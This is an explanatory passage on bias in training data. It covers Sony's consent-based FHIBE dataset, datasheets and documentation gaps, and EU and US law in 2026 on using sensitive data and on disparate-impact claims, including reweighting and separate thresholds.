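Sony AI built FHIBE, an image dataset for testing models for bias, with the consent of the people pictured. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas.

Everyone pictured in Sony's image dataset gave informed consent and can withdraw it at any time without returning the payment. Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible. It required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Participants stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Sony published information on disability and pregnancy only as totals. When several people labeled the same image, Sony kept each person's labels.

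This detail helped the researchers find the causes of some biases. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore train a model to handle different hairstyles instead of collecting more photographs of women. The researchers also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, what crime the person in a picture had committed. It gave toxic answers more often when the person had African or Asian ancestry. This result shows that the dataset can detect such bias, but BLIP-2 dates from 2023 and newer models may behave differently.

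Sony collected 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 for each image in the final dataset, excluding pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time over two to three years. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855 images.

Paying people well may also have attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the people who submitted them were not the people pictured. It then checked a random 400 of the 2,017 people who remained, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those people too. At that rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people it did not check would also have pictures online, though some may have posted their own photographs. Suppliers had offered more money for hard-to-recruit groups, such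 as older people, which gave impostors a reason to submit pictures of them. Older people were overrepresented among those whose images the team removed.

FHIBE still has gaps. Participants had to pass a short English test. Although 45% of the images come from Africa, only 0.3% come from countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. The images are also less varied than those in datasets collected from the web. Models did better on FHIBE than on web images in many tasks, so a good score on FHIBE may overstate how well a model works elsewhere.

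### Document, maintain and withdraw the dataset

Electronic components come with a datasheet that describes how they perform and what they are for. Gebru and colleagues propose one for every dataset, with questions in seven groups:

- *Motivation:* why the curator made the dataset and who paid for it.
- *Composition:* what each record represents, which groups are included, and what is missing or wrong.
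- *Collection:* how the curator obtained the data, who did the work, what they earned, and whether the people described gave consent.
- *Processing:* how the curator cleaned and labeled the data, and whether the original version still exists.
- *Uses:* what people have used the dataset for, and what they should not use it for.
- *Distribution:* who can get it and on what terms.
- *Maintenance:* who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

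Gebru and colleagues advise curators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting anything, since the answers may change their plans. They oppose automating the writing of datasheets because it is meant to make curators think. In trials at two technology companies, teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them across the other sections. A datasheet takes time to write, may expose trade secrets or legal problems, and doesn't prove that its contents are true.

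*Healthsheet* (2022) adapts the questions to medical data, using interviews and three public datasets. In its version, the hospital would explain that nurses assigned the labels, that the original records missed half of the high-need patients whom nurses examined in the south, and that nobody should use the data to set insurance premiums.

Maintenance includes examining a new sample every year, because the share of patients whom the records miss may change. The hospital should also keep a list of everyone who has a copy, or it won't be able to withdraw the data effectively. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other image datasets and found that the creators of seven had withdrawn them. They note that withdrawn datasets can still circulate as parts of other datasets. Deleting a patient's record doesn't change models already trained on it, so developers need to note which version of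 the data they used for each model.

### Whether documentation happens and whether it helps

Many curators have published data with little or no documentation. In July 2022, only 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets (28%) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, had a description page that wasn't empty, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

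Popular datasets had gaps in their documentation too. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. They first published their results in 2023, so practice may have changed since.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| What people have used the data for | 95% |
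| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the curator collected the data | 53% |
| How the curator sampled, cleaned or labeled the data | 39% |
| Whether people consented (datasets about people only) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues did not count information in the papers that accompany the datasets, so some of the missing information may be there. They also didn't check whether the information they found was correct. But they found that the websites' forms made a large difference. On two sites that had a standard place for license terms, every dataset included them, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Websites could therefore easily improve documentation by adding fields for consent and for uses to avoid, though some curators would probably fill them in carelessly.

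There is less evidence on whether documentation changes outcomes. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) cites research by Sambasivan and colleagues that identified poor documentation as a trigger in 20% of 53 cases where data problems later caused harm. *Right the docs* (2023) cites a 2021 paper in which Karen Boyd concluded that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical problems in training data. But engineers who notice a problem may not fix it. A stronger test would be to give many teams the same data, give half of them a datasheet, and compare the finished models using independently checked labels.

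### Decide whether to build the model

The examinations found high need in a fifth of patients in each part of the city. That suggests about 10,000 people have high need, but there are only 500 places. Even a perfect model would leave out 95% of them. It could still help the hospital find the most urgent cases, but spending the money on nurses might do more good. If the model costs $400,000 and each place costs $2,000, the same money would pay for 200 more places.

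If the hospital doesn't build the model, it keeps its current process, which may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. The hospital should therefore compare the model with doctors' referrals and with a simple rule, such as inviting the patients with the most chronic conditions. It can test all three on the patients whom nurses examined and count how many high-need people each one finds in the north and the south.

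The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it stop. It could reasonably stop if it can't get a better label than cost, if it has too few examined patients from the south to test the model, or if the patient panel refuses. Stopping is harder once the model is finished, because people have spent money and want something to show for it. The company shouldn't make the decision alone, since it may be paid only if the hospital goes ahead.

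### What curators and developers each have to do

Curators know how the data came about, while developers know what the model is for. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that curators can't foresee every use of a dataset. Partly for this reason, Alderman and colleagues split their recommendations between the two groups. The table extends that split to all eight decisions.

| Decision | Curator | Developer |
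|---|---|---|
| Target concept | Say what each label measures | Say what the model should predict and who could be harmed |
| Existing records | Trace and disclose their history | Check that this history suits the model's purpose |
| Whom to include | Report missing groups and test label quality | Compare the data with the people the model will serve |
| Group membership | Collect it safely or explain why not | Use it to test for gaps, and report any use in the model |
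| Labelers | Choose them and keep each person's labels | Test whether different ways of combining labels change the results |
| Consent | Obtain it and honour withdrawals | Keep to the uses people agreed to |
| Documentation | Write and update it | Read it, and record which version of the data went into each model |
| Whether to build | Refuse harmful uses of the data | Stop if the data can't support the purpose |

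A developer who uses poorly documented data still has these duties. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. If the curator can't provide one, the developer has to investigate the data or find another source. A company that collects its own training data from the web is both curator and developer, so it has both sets of duties.

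### Whether such care can scale

The main objection to collecting data this carefully is that large models need too much of it. At Sony's price of $10.75 an image, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost about $4.3 billion. Nobody could contact everyone who wrote the pages in C4, either. Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way on the scale that training requires. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that archival methods are expensive and hard to scale, and that they give curators a lot of power over what to include.

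The objection is strong against asking everyone for consent and checking every record, but much weaker against the other steps. Stating a purpose or naming sources takes little more work for a billion pages than for a thousand. Checking quality doesn't have to take more work either, because a random sample's precision depends almost entirely on its size. If reviewers read 1,000 random pages, they can estimate the share that are abusive to within about 3 percentage points, whether the collection has a million pages or a billion. Rare groups need separate samples, because African American English, for example, makes up 0.07% of C4 and would turn up less than once in 1,000 pages.

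Developers can also make decisions about categories of data instead of individual records. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes a method based on how investors balance risk and return. A developer would choose each category's share of the training mix to get the best performance while keeping the total risk below a limit set by a regulator. The risk score would cover unfairness, privacy and poor documentation. The regulator could also limit the share of any one category.

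Yalta and Yalta's proposal would be practical for very large collections, but its categories could hide the people who most need attention. For example, a strict limit on informal web text would probably remove even more African American English. Yalta and Yalta acknowledge that documenting data and managing consent don't make different categories equally fair. They illustrate their proposal with telecommunications services, so it is unclear how well it would work for a large language model.

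Developers can also concentrate their most expensive precautions on test data. FHIBE contains about 10,000 images, but it can reveal bias in models trained on hundreds of millions. Organisations can also share the cost of collecting data. Jo and Gebru give the example of libraries, which pool their resources through consortia. Because Sony published FHIBE, other developers don't have to collect the same images again.

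None of this gives people who write web pages a say in whether a model learns from their work. A developer who considers their consent essential will have to train on less data or pay for it.

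## What the law requires and limits

Suppose an employer suspects that its hiring model underrates applicants from an ethnic minority. One law may require it to look for the bias, while another restricts its use of the ethnicity data it needs to do so. If the employer finds a gap, setting a lower pass mark for the minority could close it, but discrimination law may forbid that.

The European Union has tried to make bias testing possible by adding an exception to its privacy rules. American lawyers argue mostly about correcting bias and how far an institution may consider race or sex to avoid unequal results. Both EU and US law changed in 2026.

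### What the AI Act asks of training data

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in education, hiring, lending, public benefits and policing, along with AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the developer is a "provider" and an organisation that uses the system is a "deployer".

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition that includes amendments up to July 2026. Several of its requirements bear directly on biased records:

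- Developers have to set out their assumptions about what the data measure. A hospital that used costs as its label would have to write down that costs stand for medical need.
- They have to consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them.
- They have to look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article gives special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens with police patrols.
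- They have to take "appropriate measures" against the biases they find.
- The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness or set a limit on the acceptable gap between groups. The direction of bias in Amsterdam's welfare model depended on the measure, and the city could not have used Article 10 to choose one. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late.

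The words "free of errors" also do little to keep out bad labels, because a developer who took them to mean free of clerical errors could have accepted the gradings at St George's. The duties to examine the data for bias and to state what the data measure are more likely to expose such labels.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list. A developer can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

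The AI Act originally contained such an exception in Article 10(5), for developers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

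- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
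- The developer records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The omnibus extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the bias must be likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A company that builds a chatbot can now rely on the exception to test for ethnic bias, but the extension doesn't require it to.

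The EU nearly dropped the strict necessity test for using sensitive data. When the European Commission proposed the omnibus, the EU's data-protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, recommended in a joint opinion that the use of such data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated the strict standard.

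Some of the conditions will be awkward in practice. If the hospital hires a software company to build its model, the ban on access by other parties, read literally, would stop it from sending the company its patients' ethnicity under this exception. The hospital could run the tests itself and give the company totals for each group, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. It should also repeat its tests every year, but it has to delete the data after correcting the bias unless it has another lawful reason to keep them, so it might have to ask patients for their ethnicity again.

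A separate proposal would change the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that their text would let developers process personal data to build and run AI without asking for consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on that basis, though whether they may do so is disputed. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

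### New dates for the European rules

The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The permission to use sensitive data now takes effect well before the duty to look for bias.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4a, on using sensitive data to find and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
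| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private lender that starts using a high-risk model in November 2027 won't have to meet Article 10 of the AI Act unless the model's design later changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes. The GDPR and European discrimination law still apply, and the Dutch data protection authority investigated the childcare benefits model without relying on the AI Act.

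### Treatment and impact in American law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991.

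In an employment case, the applicants first show that a practice causes a substantial difference between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it.

Biased labels can undermine this procedure. Suppose a hiring model selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 240 of 1,000 from group B. B's selection rate is 60% of A's, well below the four-fifths guideline. The employer replies that the model predicts managers' ratings very accurately. If the managers underrated people from B, the employer is defending the model with the same labels that made it biased. The applicants would then need outside evidence, such as a blind work test, to rebut the defence.

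Credit law bans lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgage lenders, who must collect it. This makes disparate impact easier to measure in mortgages than in other lending.

### The federal retreat from impact claims

On 23 April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. The order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the policy.

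The largest change documented so far is in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported on 21 April that the bureau had removed that statement. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and limits special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

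The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) quotes a report to Congress in which the bureau said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

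The bureau bases its legal argument on the credit statute's wording. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the statute lacks the language about effects found in some other discrimination laws, and that the original regulation relied only on the statute's legislative history. NCLC replies that for 50 years Congress, courts and regulators had consistently read the statute to cover disparate impact. Judges will have to decide, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has required them to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

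At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to block the rule before July, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. Both suits appear to be pending.

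Disparate impact claims are still possible under other laws. An executive order cannot repeal the employment statute, and rejected job applicants can sue under it without an agency's help. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which supports the new rule, warns mortgage lenders that they can still face impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans and other lending not tied to a home. State laws that recognise disparate impact also remain in force.

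### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on using AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments.

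Colorado's AI law never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending. A federal executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies will have to document these tools, tell people about them and respect certain consumer rights. But they will no longer have a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI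 regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the law also removes the annual assessments and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

State senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. It may help rejected applicants learn that a model was involved, but they will have to rely on ordinary discrimination law to challenge biased labels.

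An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect or using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish selection rates but not to close any gap between groups.

### Three corrections under these rules

Changing the label that a model predicts is usually the safest correction. If a hospital's model predicts chronic conditions instead of costs, two equally ill patients get the same score whatever their race, and the model never needs to know their race. The change also helps an institution defend against a disparate impact claim, because applicants could otherwise argue that it ignored a better label with a smaller disparity. In Europe, it fits Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires developers to examine what their data measure.

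An institution still faces some legal risk if it picked the label for its racial results. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although opponents of the policy said the school board had adopted it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, so lawyers can't be sure it would agree. A developer has a stronger defense if she can show the new label measures the target concept better, preferably in a document written before she saw the racial totals.

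Lawyers disagree more about *reweighting by group*. The finished model doesn't need anyone's race, so two applicants with the same features get the same score. But the developer deliberately used race to set the weights, and some people in A will lose places because of it.

Both supporters and opponents of reweighting training data to correct bias can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact lawsuit. But the court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all races. Reweighting the data before a hiring model is launched resembles designing a test, whereas reweighting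 after seeing who the model would hire looks more like throwing out the results.

An institution's reason for using weights should also matter. Reweighing the college's records to equalise the two groups lowered A's total, while correcting for a measured error rate did not change it. An institution with evidence that its assessors failed 40% of B's qualified applicants can say that it is correcting a mistake. If its only evidence is the gap in selection rates, its weights are harder to distinguish from a quota.

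In the EU, Article 4a lets developers use ethnicity data to correct bias as well as detect it, which could cover reweighting. But this is allowed only if other data could not achieve the same purpose effectively. If blind regrading would fix the labels, a developer may struggle to show that she needed ethnicity data for the correction. The article lifts only a privacy restriction, so the correction must still comply with discrimination law.

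*Separate thresholds* carry the most legal risk. If the pass mark is 60 for group A and 50 for group B, an applicant from A who scores 55 fails because of group membership. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer might argue that a résumé model isn't a "test", but few would want to rely on that. European courts have allowed some preference for women among equally qualified candidates, but not an automatic one.

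This ban can block an accurate correction. Suppose assessors missed 40% of qualified people of every type in group B. Dividing B's scores by 0.6 would correct them, and would lead to the same decisions as a cut-off of 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The statute forbids an employer to do either with a test, however good the employer's evidence. The employer can get much the same result by giving a blind examination to past applicants from both groups and training a new model on their exam scores, though that costs more.

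### The dispute over impact rules

Supporters of impact rules argue that the rules expose injustice that nobody intended or recorded. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that ending the rules increases the risk that lenders will use harmful algorithms. The supporters' argument is strong when training data is biased, because a model that copies old decisions through hundreds of proxies may leave none of the direct evidence of intent that the CFPB now looks for.

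Opponents of impact rules argue that if unequal numbers can lead to a lawsuit, institutions will equalize them by considering race, and so treat individuals unfairly. New Haven's firefighters are their best example. The worry is greatest when a company can't easily prove that its model is valid, because matching the percentages may be the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit. It is weaker when courts accept good evidence that a gap reflects a real difference relevant to the decision. The lender whose accurate records show more defaults in a formerly redlined district could offer that defence, so impact rules don't necessarily require equal results.

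Impact rules can also miss serious bias. The American health algorithm would have passed a simple comparison of selection rates. It would probably also have satisfied a rule against intentional discrimination, because there was no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage Black patients.

There is little evidence on how the federal retreat will affect borrowers. A critic quoted by National Mortgage News said the CFPB had admitted it often lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits and costs. According to the same article, the rule will probably affect the firms that lenders hire to check their compliance with fair-lending law. If lenders cut back on those checks, fewer of them will learn whether their models are biased.
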